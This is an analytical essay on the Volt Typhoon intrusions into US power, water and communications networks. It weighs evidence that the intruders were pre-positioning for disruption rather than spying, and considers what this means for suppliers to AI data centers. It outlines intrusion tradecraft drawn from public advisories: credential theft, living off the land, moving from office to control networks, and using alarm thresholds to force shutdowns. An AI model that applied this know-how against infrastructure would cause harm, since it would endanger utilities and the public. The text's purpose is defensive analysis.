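# Volt Typhoon's access to US infrastructure as a precedent for footholds near AI data centers

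## What a foothold is and why its purpose is hard to read

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into the computer networks of US power, water, transport and communications operators and quietly kept their access. US agencies concluded in February 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. The hackers had not yet disrupted any of them, so the agencies had to infer their purpose.

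A foothold is unauthorized access to a network that an intruder keeps for later use. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping a foothold in peacetime so that the intruder can disrupt a system later. Cyber espionage means breaking into a network to collect information, without disrupting it. A foothold can serve either purpose, and the victim learns which one well after discovering the foothold, and often well after identifying the intruder.

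### Office computers and control computers

A utility uses information technology (IT) for office work such as email, billing, staff accounts and shared files, and operational technology (OT) to run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling. In an electricity network, OT sends readings from remote field stations to a control center and carries commands back. Water, oil and gas networks use similar systems, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute. A company may lose records because of an error in an office system, but an error in a control system can open a breaker or overfill a tank. NIST also warns that false readings can lead human operators to take the damaging step themselves.

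Plant control systems used to run on special hardware with proprietary protocols, isolated from office and other networks. Companies then wanted to connect them to business systems and access them remotely, so they brought ordinary computers, operating systems and network links into the plant. Because most of the old isolation is gone, NIST now recommends firewalls or one-way gateways between office and plant networks, with separate passwords for each.

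An intruder who wants the control systems usually starts in the office network, because office machines receive email from strangers and accept remote logins, which a well-designed control network does not. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a guide for the security training institute SANS, notes that corporate networks also contain a great deal of information about the industrial process and its engineering. A supplier's network may hold project files or a remote link into the plant. Some operators have connected control equipment directly to the internet, so some intruders can reach it without going through the office network. Hackers in the BlackEnergy campaigns of the mid-2010s targeted such devices.

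### From entry to effect

An intruder may get in by sending an employee a document with hidden code, exploiting a flaw in a device that faces the internet, or logging in to the company's remote-access service with a stolen password. Once inside, the intruder sets up a channel for sending commands and receiving replies. A careful intruder sets up several channels to keep access if defenders find one.

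The intruder next obtains the usernames and passwords of employees, preferably administrators, whose accounts can reach most systems. With these credentials, the intruder surveys the network and begins lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine to others in the same organization. The sample attack path in *FY23 RVA Analysis* (2024), a study by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), follows the same order, from credentials to discovery, lateral movement, and then the collection and removal of sensitive data. In a utility, an intruder also uses lateral movement to get from IT to OT.

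The intruder then has to stay, through restarts, password changes and security sweeps. One way to stay unnoticed is living off the land, which NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) describes as using tools already on the victim's system instead of introducing malicious code. A joint advisory by US and allied agencies, *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection* (May 2023), named some of the Windows tools that one Chinese group favored, including PowerShell, which administrators use every day to automate their work. The agencies warned defenders that many of the traces could equally come from legitimate administration. Investigators also lose a clue to the intruder's purpose, because they have no malware to study. Malware written to manipulate a particular controller, for example, would reveal what its author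 intended.

Up to this point, a spy and a saboteur have done the same things, and only the effect separates them. The spy copies information out, while an intruder who is pre-positioning waits before taking the final step of cutting the power or halting the pumps. A defender who arrives during the wait finds entry, stolen passwords, lateral movement and persistence, but no effect.

Stolen files don't reveal an intruder's purpose either, because a diagram of a substation is as useful to an analyst writing a report on the US grid as to an engineer planning to switch part of it off. Assante and Lee divide an attack on a control system into two stages, and they put everything described so far into the first, which they say would traditionally count as espionage. In the second stage, the attackers use the copied data to build a tool for that particular plant and test it on similar equipment before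 delivering it. They normally do this work out of the victim's sight, and it can leave a considerable gap between the break-in and the attack. Assante and Lee suggest that governments may notice somebody acquiring unusual control equipment for the tests, a sign that few utilities could detect.

The US military's own terminology shows the same overlap. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) recounts that in 2010 the Pentagon defined "Cyber Operations in Preparation of the Environment" as work inside networks that prepares for later military operations. The definition covers identifying data, network configurations and physical structures to find weak points, and securing future access for use in "anticipated hostilities". The Pentagon called these functions "non-intelligence", although a spy would also perform most of them.

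### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan built a general argument on this uncertainty. He started from the security dilemma, an idea that scholars of international relations have used since the 1950s. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbor cannot be sure of that purpose, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. Buchanan argues in three steps that hacking reproduces this pattern.

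He begins with attack, because a state that wants to be able to damage a network in wartime has to enter it in peacetime. Unlike a missile, which an army can develop at home before choosing a target, a cyber weapon that does precise damage has to be built for particular machines. Its makers need to study those machines from the inside, and the weapon seldom works anywhere else. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, followed months if not years of reconnaissance, and Buchanan and Cunningham note that its code could not have been used on North Korean centrifuges. Crude attacks are an exception. The Iranian hackers who harassed US banks in 2012 needed no such preparation, but they did little harm.

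A state needs to enter a rival's networks early even if it hopes never to attack. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a book review (Kello, 2017), highlights Nitro Zeus, a US operation against Iran. American hackers penetrated Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems in case nuclear diplomacy failed, while the US government was trying to make it succeed. An Iranian official who found the intrusion could hardly have guessed that Washington preferred a deal.

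Defenders also break into networks, though this is less well known. Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, dealt with a group of Chinese intruders it had code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. NSA hackers traced the group back to its base and penetrated five of the computers it worked from. There they found information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the source code of new tools, all of which US network defenders could use to recognize and block intrusions. The NSA's aim was defensive, but a Chinese technician who discovered it on those computers would have had no way of knowing that.

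The third step is that victims who find an intruder in an important network can't easily tell why it is there, because the access looks much the same whether the purpose is to prepare an attack, keep one available as a contingency, conduct ordinary spying or search for threats. Rebecca Slayton, who reviewed the book in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), adds that states also hack for economic and political advantage that has little to do with securing their own networks.

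An intruder's purpose can also change. The hackers who wiped computers at Sony, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the casino company Sands needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would have given them. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the first of Ukraine's two blackouts caused by hackers, in 2015, began as an espionage operation. A promise only to watch would therefore offer little reassurance, since even a sincere intruder could change plans the next day. Making the promise would also reveal the intrusion. So victims have to judge an intrusion by what it would let the intruder do. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter remarked that it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks".

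Buchanan concludes that two states could end up in a conflict that neither wants. Leaders who find an intruder during a crisis might strike first. He expects their interpretation of the intrusion to depend on how critical the network is, how much they trust the other state and how dangerous they think hacking is in general. The last two factors depend on the victim, who could therefore see the same foothold as routine spying in a calm year and as preparation for an attack in a tense one. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes the most serious version of this risk, in which a nuclear-armed state mistakes espionage for an attack on its deterrent.

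The historical record only partly supports this conclusion. In his reply to the roundtable's reviewers, Buchanan cited an episode from 1998, when US officials found hackers in military networks and feared a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The hackers were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. The officials misjudged the purpose of the intrusion because they suspected the wrong culprit, so the episode is better evidence that people assume the worst when they lack information than that different motives look alike. It also ended without the use of force. Jon Lindsay, another of the reviewers, observed that states hit by hackers had usually done nothing, imposed sanctions or replied covertly. He added that an attacker who values an intrusion for its intelligence has a reason not to waste it on sabotage. Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a physical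 strike. He feared what might happen if a state discovered an intrusion during an existing crisis, and in 2018 there was no such case to examine.

### What target and behavior give away

Lindsay doubted that misreadings lead to war. A more basic objection is that victims can infer something about an intruder's motive from its choice of target and what it does inside.

Spies target ministries, arms makers and telephone companies because these hold information that a foreign government wants. The controls of a small water utility hold very little such information, but they can be used to stop the pumps. If an intruder works hard to get into the utility, takes almost nothing of intelligence value and stays, espionage is a poor explanation. Defense is also a poor explanation, because a state worried about hackers would look on the hackers' own computers, as the NSA did.

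Buchanan accepts part of this. He and Cunningham wrote that intruders are more likely to use industrial control systems to prepare attacks than to gather intelligence, though not always. They were more cautious about inferring purpose from an intruder's behavior. A burst of traffic between an intruder and the code left in a network might point to an attack, but routine collection can produce the same burst, and an attack can come without one.

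*A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) puts more weight on the differences. It compares Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, known for intrusions into telephone and internet companies. Both groups lived off the land, so technique alone would not tell them apart. The paper separates them by objective and timing, because information from a telephone company is useful to a spy at once, while unused access to critical infrastructure is valuable mainly for what it would allow in a future crisis. US agencies also cited Volt Typhoon's targets and behavior when they set aside traditional espionage as an explanation in AA24-038A, their joint advisory of February 2024 on how the group broke into American infrastructure and stayed there.

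The objection refutes the strong claim that a victim can never tell these motives apart. It works best for a network with only one plausible use, such as one that controls pumps, and much less well for one that carries both secrets and a vital service, such as a telephone network. It also doesn't settle the question about intent that Buchanan's argument raised. Target choice may show that an intruder wants the ability to disrupt, but the intruder would need the same foothold in the same pumping station whether it planned to use it next month, was insuring against a war that nobody wants, or meant it as a deterrent threat.

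### What an AI data center draws from outside

An AI data center houses many thousands of specialized chips that train or run AI models, and it relies heavily on outside suppliers. Electricity arrives through substations and transmission lines, in the hundreds of megawatts at large sites, with batteries and generators as a reserve. Many sites use water from a local utility to cool the chips. Fiber links, often owned by telecommunications companies, connect the site to its users, its engineers and other data centers. Each of these suppliers has its own IT and OT, which the data center's owner usually neither controls nor monitors. A foothold in one of them might belong to a spy interested in the AI company, or to a military planner who wants access to the whole region's grid and hasn't considered the data center. It might also belong to someone who wants the ability to interrupt a training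 run, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce a model. Volt Typhoon is a precedent for working out which of these purposes an intruder has, and for what a government may assume when it cannot tell.

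## What US agencies found in 2023 and 2024, and why they ruled out espionage

In May 2023, Microsoft was the first to say publicly that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications links, a claim it made with moderate confidence. In February 2024, after investigating intrusions at the victims, three US agencies made a wider claim about disruption with high confidence.

### Microsoft's report and the hunting guide

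On May 24, 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported that Volt Typhoon had been breaking into infrastructure organizations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. Guam is a US island territory in the western Pacific with a major American military presence (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2023). The victims were in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education.

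Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt critical communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. This judgment did not cover water or power, or whether the group had decided to use that ability.

In the same report, Microsoft described Volt Typhoon as a group that typically spies, and wrote that its behavior suggested it "intends to perform espionage and maintain access" for as long as possible. This can be true alongside the judgment about disruption, since a group that normally spies may receive a new task or may collect information to prepare an attack, but Microsoft did not explain how it got from one to the other. Most of what it documented was technique that a spy could also have used. The intruders entered through Fortinet security devices, stole passwords, typed commands by hand, packed data into password-protected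 archives and sent their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers. The judgment about disruption must have rested on who the victims were, or on evidence that Microsoft did not publish. Microsoft admitted that it could not see other parts of the group's activity, and gave this as one reason for going public.

On the same day, CISA and six other US and allied agencies published their joint advisory on living off the land. It was a hunting guide that listed commands, file names and log entries for defenders to look for. The agencies credited private companies with discovering that the activity affected US infrastructure networks, but offered no judgment about its purpose. The claim in May 2023 that the hackers were preparing for disruption came from Microsoft.

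### The hearing of January 31, 2024

Eight months later four senior officials gave the government's view in public testimony, recorded in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024). Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, said that China's hackers were positioning themselves to "wreak havoc" if and when China decided to strike. Harry Coker, the national cyber director, said that Volt Typhoon had focused "not on financial gain or espionage" but on gaining deep access to critical systems, in order to hinder US military mobilization early in a conflict. Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, said that the agency's teams had found and removed Chinese intrusions in aviation, water, energy and transport, and that these were probably "the tip of the iceberg".

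Much of the argument at the hearing was by elimination. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that the intrusions had no economic benefit and no pure intelligence rationale, which left only destruction. General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, said, "There is no reason for them to be in our water." He added that responsible democracies do not target civilian infrastructure. That claim is hard to reconcile with Nitro Zeus, the US operation that penetrated Iran's financial and transport systems.

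Easterly also cited Chinese military doctrine, which she said calls for inducing "societal panic" in an adversary. She said China had seen a small example of this in May 2021, when a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline cut fuel supplies on the East Coast for several days. In her view, China expected that disruption on a far larger scale would crush the American will to defend Taiwan. Such doctrine gives investigators a reason to expect pre-positioning before they examine a network. It can't establish that a particular intruder in a utility is carrying it out, and it may lead investigators to interpret ambiguous traces as preparation for an attack.

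Some of the politicians claimed more than the evidence showed. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the hackers' purpose was to install malware that would cause damage once activated, and Gallagher compared the intrusions to bombs on bridges and power plants. Easterly corrected them later in the session. "This is actually not a malware issue," she said, because the intruders were living off the land and looked like any other administrator. The FBI had just removed malware, under a court order, from the hijacked routers that hid the intruders' traffic, but those routers were not the targets.

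The officials were less definite about what China would do with its access. Gallagher asked whether China meant to hold the United States hostage, so that it would be afraid to respond in a crisis, or to cause casualties. Easterly agreed but didn't say which. Nakasone said China was trying to give itself "options in crisis or conflict". The next day, China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Energy Daily.

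### Advisory AA24-038A

A week after the hearing, on February 7, 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published their evidence in advisory AA24-038A. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and six other US and allied agencies co-signed it. The three US agencies wrote that Volt Typhoon's targets and behavior were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage or intelligence gathering operations". They assessed with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself on IT networks so that it could move to operational technology (OT) and disrupt it.

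The agencies' assessment was firmer than Microsoft's and wider in scope. Microsoft had written about communications across the Pacific, while the agencies wrote about the control of physical equipment in several sectors, mainly communications, energy, transport and water. They based the assessment on what they had learned since Microsoft's report from responding to intrusions at infrastructure organizations, which had convinced them that the activity disclosed in May 2023 was part of a broader campaign. In their joint announcement, which the Transportation Security Administration also published, they said Chinese hacking had shifted in recent years from a focus on espionage to pre-positioning.

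The agencies found that the intruders adapted their methods to each victim but usually followed the same eight steps:

1. They study the organization before breaking in, including its network layout, its security measures, its key IT staff and the normal habits of its users.
2. They exploit a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a router or firewall, and then connect through the victim's remote-access service.
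3. They obtain an administrator's password, often through a further software flaw. In some cases they found one stored carelessly on the device they had just broken into.
4. They use that password to reach the domain controller, the server that manages logins across a Windows network.
5. They explore the network with built-in tools, and extract records of who logs in and when.
6. They copy the domain controller's database, which holds the usernames and the scrambled passwords of every account.
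7. They probably unscramble the passwords on their own computers, out of the victim's sight.
8. They use the recovered passwords to explore further, often looking for a way into OT.

Almost any capable intruder in a corporate network might take the first seven steps. The search for OT is different, and the agencies cited several cases of it. In some networks the intruders tried to log in to control equipment with default passwords. In others they already had working passwords for OT systems from the stolen database. In one confirmed case they moved into a control system, and from there they could have moved to another.

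The agencies gave the most detail about an intrusion at a water and wastewater organization. Over nine months the intruders moved from its remote-access service to a file server, a domain controller, a database management server and finally a server that ran virtual machines and sat next to the OT network. There they listed the saved sessions in a program that administrators use to connect to remote equipment, including sessions for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies wrote that the intruders "potentially had access" to these systems, which is a weaker claim than saying they used that access.

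The February 2024 advisory also gives examples of what an intruder could do with access to OT, including disrupting energy and water controls and manipulating the heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms. The agencies did not report that anyone had manipulated these server-room systems, but this is their closest example to the case of an AI data center. Computers that lose their cooling have to shut down or risk damage, so an intruder could disrupt them without breaking into any of them.

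### Would a spy have left the same traces?

The agencies listed their evidence and their conclusion, but they didn't show how much each finding contributed. One way to judge this is to divide the probability of the finding if the intruders were pre-positioning by its probability if they were spies. Suppose nine in ten intruders of either kind would renew their stolen passwords. Finding that an intruder did so wouldn't change the odds. But if nine in ten intruders who were pre-positioning would try the stolen logins on control equipment, and only one in ten spies would, finding such an attempt would multiply the odds of pre-positioning by nine. Nobody has real figures of this kind, so the comparison is a matter of judgment.

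#### The choice of victims

Small utilities are poor targets for a spy. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the agency had found the hackers at targets with "no reasonable espionage benefit", The Record reported. Brandon Wales, CISA's executive director, said at the same event that the victims were a broad range of small and medium-sized infrastructure companies, not the largest ones.

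The argument against espionage is weaker than it looks because the February 2024 advisory describes some of the small victims as providers of critical services to larger organizations or key locations. An intruder who wants to disrupt a military base might choose the utility that supplies it, but a spy might also break into a small supplier to reach a better-protected customer.

The agencies' sample of victims was also selective, because they were responding to intrusions at infrastructure operators. Microsoft's list of victims included organizations in government, education and information technology. The security company Secureworks, which calls the group BRONZE SILHOUETTE, described it as a cyberespionage group that targets US government and defense organizations. The group's victims look more mixed than the agencies' sample. This leaves open the possibility that the same hackers both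 spied and prepared for sabotage, for different customers, though it doesn't explain why a spy would want the controls of a water system.

The targeting of water and electricity companies is strong evidence that the aim was not espionage, but the targeting of communications companies, which the agencies named first among the affected sectors, is weak evidence.

#### Little activity after the passwords were stolen

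The agencies found that once the intruders had working accounts, they did very little except explore. The agencies took this as a sign that the intruders wanted to keep their access rather than exploit it immediately. A spy normally breaks in to collect information and keeps collecting it, so a long period of inactivity is more likely if the intruder is waiting for an event than if it is spying.

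The agencies overstated their case when they endorsed security companies' reports that the intruders "do not exfiltrate data", meaning that they do not copy it out. According to the same advisory, the intruders searched one victim's file server and probably removed several compressed archives containing diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear. Elsewhere they took a network administrator's browsing history and came back about four months later for the saved passwords. On one domain controller they kept a file that recorded a user's keystrokes and open windows. These cases better fit the agencies' narrower statement that the group mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later.

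The lack of evidence that files were copied is also hard to interpret. The intruders deleted logs selectively, and the agencies had warned in May 2023 that default settings record little of what someone does with built-in tools. Investigators may find no trace of copying because nobody copied any files, or because the traces were deleted or never recorded. The finding still favors pre-positioning over espionage, but less strongly than it would if the logs were complete.

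#### Repeated theft of the same password database

At one victim, the intruders probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. At another, they copied it twice in nine months, and at a third, a security company saw them collecting passwords at regular intervals. Employees leave and passwords change, so an intruder who wants to keep access has to steal them again.

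This shows that the intruders meant to stay, but it is almost no evidence of why, because a spy also needs working passwords. Secureworks found the same behavior when it investigated an intrusion in June 2022 by hackers it regarded as spies. They had probably been in that network since May 2021, and they had copied the same kind of database with the same built-in Windows tools.

#### Access for at least five years

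In some networks, the agencies saw signs that the intruders had kept their access for at least five years. That puts the earliest footholds in early 2019 or before, more than two years earlier than the mid-2021 start Microsoft gave for the campaign. Like the password thefts, a long stay fits both explanations, because spies also have reason to keep their access for as long as it produces intelligence.

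The long stay is stronger evidence against espionage when combined with the lack of activity. Each return visit takes work and risks discovery, so an organization that keeps returning for years presumably expects to gain something. If it has taken little information of value, that gain probably lies in the future. But the lack of activity, the repeated thefts and the long stay all follow from the intruders maintaining access, so an analyst who counted them as independent evidence would become far too confident.

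#### Testing access to control equipment

The hardest finding to explain as espionage is that the intruders tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. That equipment holds little a spy would want, and the attempts were deliberate, since those passwords are useless for reading the company's email. An intruder pre-positioning for a later attack, however, has to find out at some point whether it can reach that equipment.

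Espionage could explain some of this activity. The agencies reported that some of the equipment belonged to the same Windows domain as the office computers, so an intruder mapping the domain would have come across it and might have tried to log in just to be thorough. A state might also want to know how American utilities are built, either to help its own industry or to assess US resilience. These explanations are strained for an intruder who went through several servers to reach a machine beside the OT network and then looked up the connections to pumping and treatment sites, though less so for a single failed login.

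The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of confirmed cases. The agencies wrote that the intruders "often" looked for OT access, but the agencies confirmed only one movement into a control system and did not publish how many victims showed any OT activity. Their conclusion that the intruders were pre-positioning rather than spying depends heavily on this finding and on the choice of victims, and both are clearest at utilities.

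### How far the agencies ruled out espionage

The evidence supports the agencies' view that ordinary spying cannot account for the intrusions into water and energy companies. It gives less support to the claim that espionage played no part. The agencies referred to "traditional" espionage, but Gallagher and Coker dropped that qualifier when they described the campaign to the public. An intruder who collects diagrams of switchgear is still gathering intelligence, but for military planners to use.

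Other officials were more open to the access serving both purposes. Major General Lorna Mahlock, commander of the US Cyber National Mission Force, said the Chinese hackers had access to critical infrastructure "not just for foreign intelligence-collection" (Demarest, 2024, *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says*). Wray told the committee that when asked which of several aims China is pursuing, the answer is usually "all of the above", although he was speaking of Chinese hacking in general. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) still calls Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign, and in the same sentence reports the assessment that it was pre-positioning for a conflict over Taiwan.

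### What the public has not seen

Krishnamoorthi acknowledged at the hearing that malicious Chinese code had not yet disrupted any US network. Without an attack to show whether the hackers could cause disruption, the agencies had to base their conclusion on the hackers' preparations alone.

The agencies also did not publish any destructive code. The tools they described finding on victims' networks carried hidden communications or collected passwords. In a March 2024 fact sheet, the FBI and its partners told infrastructure executives that the group did not rely on malware to keep its access. But the absence of destructive code is only weak evidence for espionage. Someone who can log in as a plant operator may be able to stop a pump with the operator's own software, and attackers who do need a special tool would normally build and test it elsewhere.

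The agencies also produced no intercepted order, planning document or defector who could describe the hackers' instructions. They named no Chinese ministry or military unit as responsible. Nakasone told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the NSA had "very, very good insight" into Chinese intent, but gave no evidence for it in public. The government clearly had sources beyond the victims' computers. Wray testified that in 2023 the FBI used information collected under Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, to spot Chinese hackers starting to target a US transport hub, and warned the operator in time. If similar intelligence also revealed Volt Typhoon's purpose, the agencies' high confidence may have a stronger basis than the evidence they published, but outsiders cannot check this.

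The number of victims is also unclear. Krishnamoorthi put it at about two dozen, and Wales later said that any figure was probably an underestimate. Because the agencies withheld the victims' names, readers can't tell whether the three domain controllers, the stolen diagrams and the entry into a control system involved several organizations or just one. A pattern across many utilities would be much better evidence of a policy than a single thorough intrusion. The agencies did treat some doubtful evidence carefully. They reported suspicious logins to one victim's cloud service but declined to attribute them to Volt Typhoon because they could not establish a link.

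The allied governments that signed the advisory differed in how they assessed their own exposure as of February 2024. Canada's cyber agency judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to US infrastructure, but that a disruption in the United States would probably hurt Canada too because the two countries' systems are connected. The Australian and New Zealand agencies judged that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. The British agency signed without adding an assessment of the United Kingdom. Only the US agencies made the high-confidence judgment about what the hackers intended.

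## What the intruders took from energy companies

The US agencies withheld the names of Volt Typhoon's victims, but one victim, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, has described its experience in public. The small, publicly owned utility is about 30 miles northwest of Boston and serves some 15,000 people in the towns of Littleton and Boxborough. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, has given several interviews. Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial control systems, worked on the case and published a study of it in 2025. Dragos calls the intruders VOLTZITE, its name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon.

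### The Littleton intrusion

On Friday, November 17, 2023, an FBI agent phoned Lawler, told him that hackers were in the utility's network, and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought the call was a scam and hung up. He told Jessica Lyons of The Register that he then called the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered. Federal officials arrived the following Monday.

The agent had said that Littleton was one of about 200 victims. The American Public Power Association described them as critical infrastructure organizations, while Lawler spoke of 200 utilities in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*. That figure is far higher than the two dozen victims Krishnamoorthi mentioned at the House hearing ten weeks later, but it is secondhand, from Lawler's account of what officials told him.

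The intruders entered through a FortiGate 300D firewall. Fortinet had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor that managed the utility's network still hadn't installed it in August 2023. Once inside, the intruders used stolen logins and installed no malware, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*. The network was flat, so an administrator's password gave access to all of it. Dragos found that the intruders had moved between machines using ordinary Windows file-sharing and remote-desktop functions, and had come close to the utility's operational technology (OT). CBS News reported that they did not gain control of it.

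Littleton had already begun installing Dragos's sensors under a government-funded program. The sensors helped show where the intruders had been, but the utility learned of the break-in from the FBI.

Federal officials then asked Lawler to leave the firewall unpatched for about another month so they could watch the intruders. Lawler agreed, but was uneasy that the utility had "willingly, knowingly left the vulnerability open". The intruders were gone by about a week before Christmas. With help from CISA, the utility rebuilt its network from scratch to avoid carrying over a hidden way back in, and isolated the network's key parts from one another. In August 2024 government testers spent three weeks trying to break in, and the new defenses held.

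News reports put the length of the intrusion at more than 300 days. The figure comes from Dragos, which told the trade publication SecurityWeek that the hackers had been inside since February 2023 (*China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*). Even if the hackers arrived on February 1, the FBI called the utility 289 days later. The total exceeds 300 only if it includes the extra month in which officials were watching, and only if the hackers arrived before the last week of February. A safer estimate is that they had been there for about nine months when the utility found out and about ten when they were removed.

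### What they copied

Dragos's public statements about Littleton don't quite confirm the claim, made in many accounts, that the hackers stole operating procedures and maps of the grid. In the case study, the company wrote that the group had broken in to collect data on OT systems and that it got no sensitive customer data. Dragos told SecurityWeek that the intruders "were aiming to exfiltrate" operating procedures and data on the spatial layout of the grid, which leaves open how much they got. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that Dragos found evidence that data had left the network, but said that continuing law enforcement operations prevented it from sharing much more. Lawler told Lyons that the hackers had reached the utility's servers, but he would not say that anything related to its substation or engineering was compromised.

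A much fuller list appears in an earlier Dragos brief, by Hanrahan (2024), in *VOLTZITE Espionage Operations Targeting U.S. Critical Systems*. In early 2023, the group broke into a US water and electric utility that Hanrahan does not name. It took:

- details of how the utility ran its operations
- the settings of its control equipment and of its SCADA system, which collects readings from remote sites and sends commands to them
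- a list of critical customers
- data from its geographic information system (GIS), the digital map on which a utility records its lines, substations and other equipment

This utility is very probably Littleton, which also supplied water and electricity and was adopting Dragos's monitoring in late 2023. Hanrahan describes what Dragos found at the utility in nearly the same words as the Littleton case study.

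The US agencies' February 2024 advisory may also describe Littleton. It reported that intruders had probably entered one victim's network through an unpatched FortiGate 300D. The nine-month intrusion at a water organization also fits, since the files stolen there seem to have included documents on electrical equipment. These details don't prove a match. If all three accounts do concern Littleton, the early public evidence that Volt Typhoon stole control-system data comes mostly from one utility, and counting three victims would overstate how common such theft was. Lawler's remark would then be mistaken, or would mean only that nobody had tampered with the substation.

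### What a map adds to a password

With a stolen password, an intruder can log in to the computer that controls a set of breakers. The password doesn't show which breaker supplies a hospital, or whether a second line would take over if the first failed. An intruder who guessed might black out a few streets for an hour.

GIS data supplies much of this information, because it records how the equipment connects as well as where it stands. Hanrahan writes that it could reveal single points of failure (equipment with no backup) across a wide area, and so show an attacker where to concentrate. The list of critical customers would show whose supply the utility most wants to protect. Operating procedures would help an attacker predict how staff will respond, and SCADA settings would help the attacker match an entry on a control screen to a physical device.

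The group also seems to have taken an interest in disaster recovery. In January 2024, Dragos found evidence of an intrusion into the GIS network that served the emergency services of a large US city. Hanrahan suggests that an attacker could use such data to find the weakest points in a city's disaster plans and to delay the return of power after an outage.

Stolen maps also stay useful for longer than stolen passwords. Littleton could cancel every login and redesign its computer network, and Dragos wrote that the new design removed "any advantages for the adversary". That may be true of the computers, but the substations and power lines are still where they were. If the intruders did copy the map, they kept most of what they had learned about the grid even after they lost access.

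A map of Littleton's grid alone would be of little use for a large attack, though, because the utility owns no power plants or transmission lines and a map of its grid can't show a region's weak points. The data would be much more useful when combined with similar data from dozens of neighboring utilities.

### Why the agencies wrote that the group did not copy data

The advisory itself describes a case in which the intruders probably stole diagrams. Taken literally, the agencies' remark that the intruders did not exfiltrate data contradicts this. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command from 2024 until April 2025, made a similar remark to CBS News, saying that the hackers gain access and then try to lie dormant, and that they are "not spending more time collecting intelligence".

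The two accounts are compatible if the copying was brief and selective. Hanrahan describes a quick theft of data soon after the break-in, followed by a return to the network months later. Anyone who watched only the later period would have seen an intruder doing very little. At Littleton, federal officials began watching in late 2023, about nine months after the hackers arrived, and the Dragos sensors had gone in that August at the earliest. The agencies may also have been thinking of the continuous, bulk collection of email or personal records that spies often carry out, which nobody has reported at Littleton. Copying a few archives of engineering documents is a smaller theft, and an intruder might need to do it only once.

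So the remark is best read as a description of how the group usually behaves once it has passwords. The exceptions matter more, because they show what the group thought was worth the risk of copying. Haugh also said that the intrusions had no value for foreign intelligence, which is true only if the term excludes intelligence for military planners. Dragos used the word "espionage" in the title of its 2024 brief and described the group's intent as long-term espionage and data theft, in the same month that the agencies discounted traditional espionage. Part of this disagreement is over words, since Dragos also judged, with moderate confidence, that the group wanted lasting access for "follow-on actions in the future".

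### Why Littleton?

Lawler explained that "we had a hole and they found it". The agencies reported that the group uses Shodan, Censys and similar search engines, which list devices exposed to the internet. Such a search could have turned up Littleton's firewall even if no one in the group had heard of the town.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, sees the campaign as more deliberate. Fortune (2024) quoted him telling reporters that its targets in telecommunications and electric power were "very strategic" and "not a spray and pray". The agencies' point that some small victims serve more important customers doesn't seem to apply to Littleton, which CBS News described as not a major supplier to the federal government or a military base. Haugh suggested instead that trouble at home would distract the United States and slow its mobilization during a crisis in the Pacific. Failures in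 many towns at once might do that, though a failure in one small town hardly could.

Both explanations can be true if the hackers chose the sector deliberately and then broke into whichever utilities were vulnerable. In that case, the choice of Littleton in particular is weak evidence of their intent. Their ten-month stay and search for data on its control systems are better evidence, because an intruder who had entered a small utility by accident would have had little reason to do either.

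### Configuration files and alarm data

In its annual review of February 2025, Dragos called VOLTZITE "arguably the most crucial threat group to track in critical infrastructure" and reported that it was still stealing GIS data, diagrams of OT networks and operating instructions. Dragos (2026) reported more serious activity during 2025, when the group broke into cellular gateways (small routers that connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network) and used them to reach the operations of US pipeline companies. From there it moved to engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to program and adjust a plant's controllers. It manipulated the software on them to extract configuration files and alarm data, and Dragos concluded that it was investigating what conditions would make a process shut down.

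A configuration file records how a controller is set up, including which sensors it reads and how it responds to them. Alarm data can show the limits beyond which the system warns its operators or stops the equipment. With both, an attacker might be able to stop equipment without breaking anything. For example, if a pump stops whenever the pressure passes a certain value, a false reading above that value could be enough to make the plant's own protection system stop it. An attacker could use a map to choose a site, and these files to help work out how to halt it.

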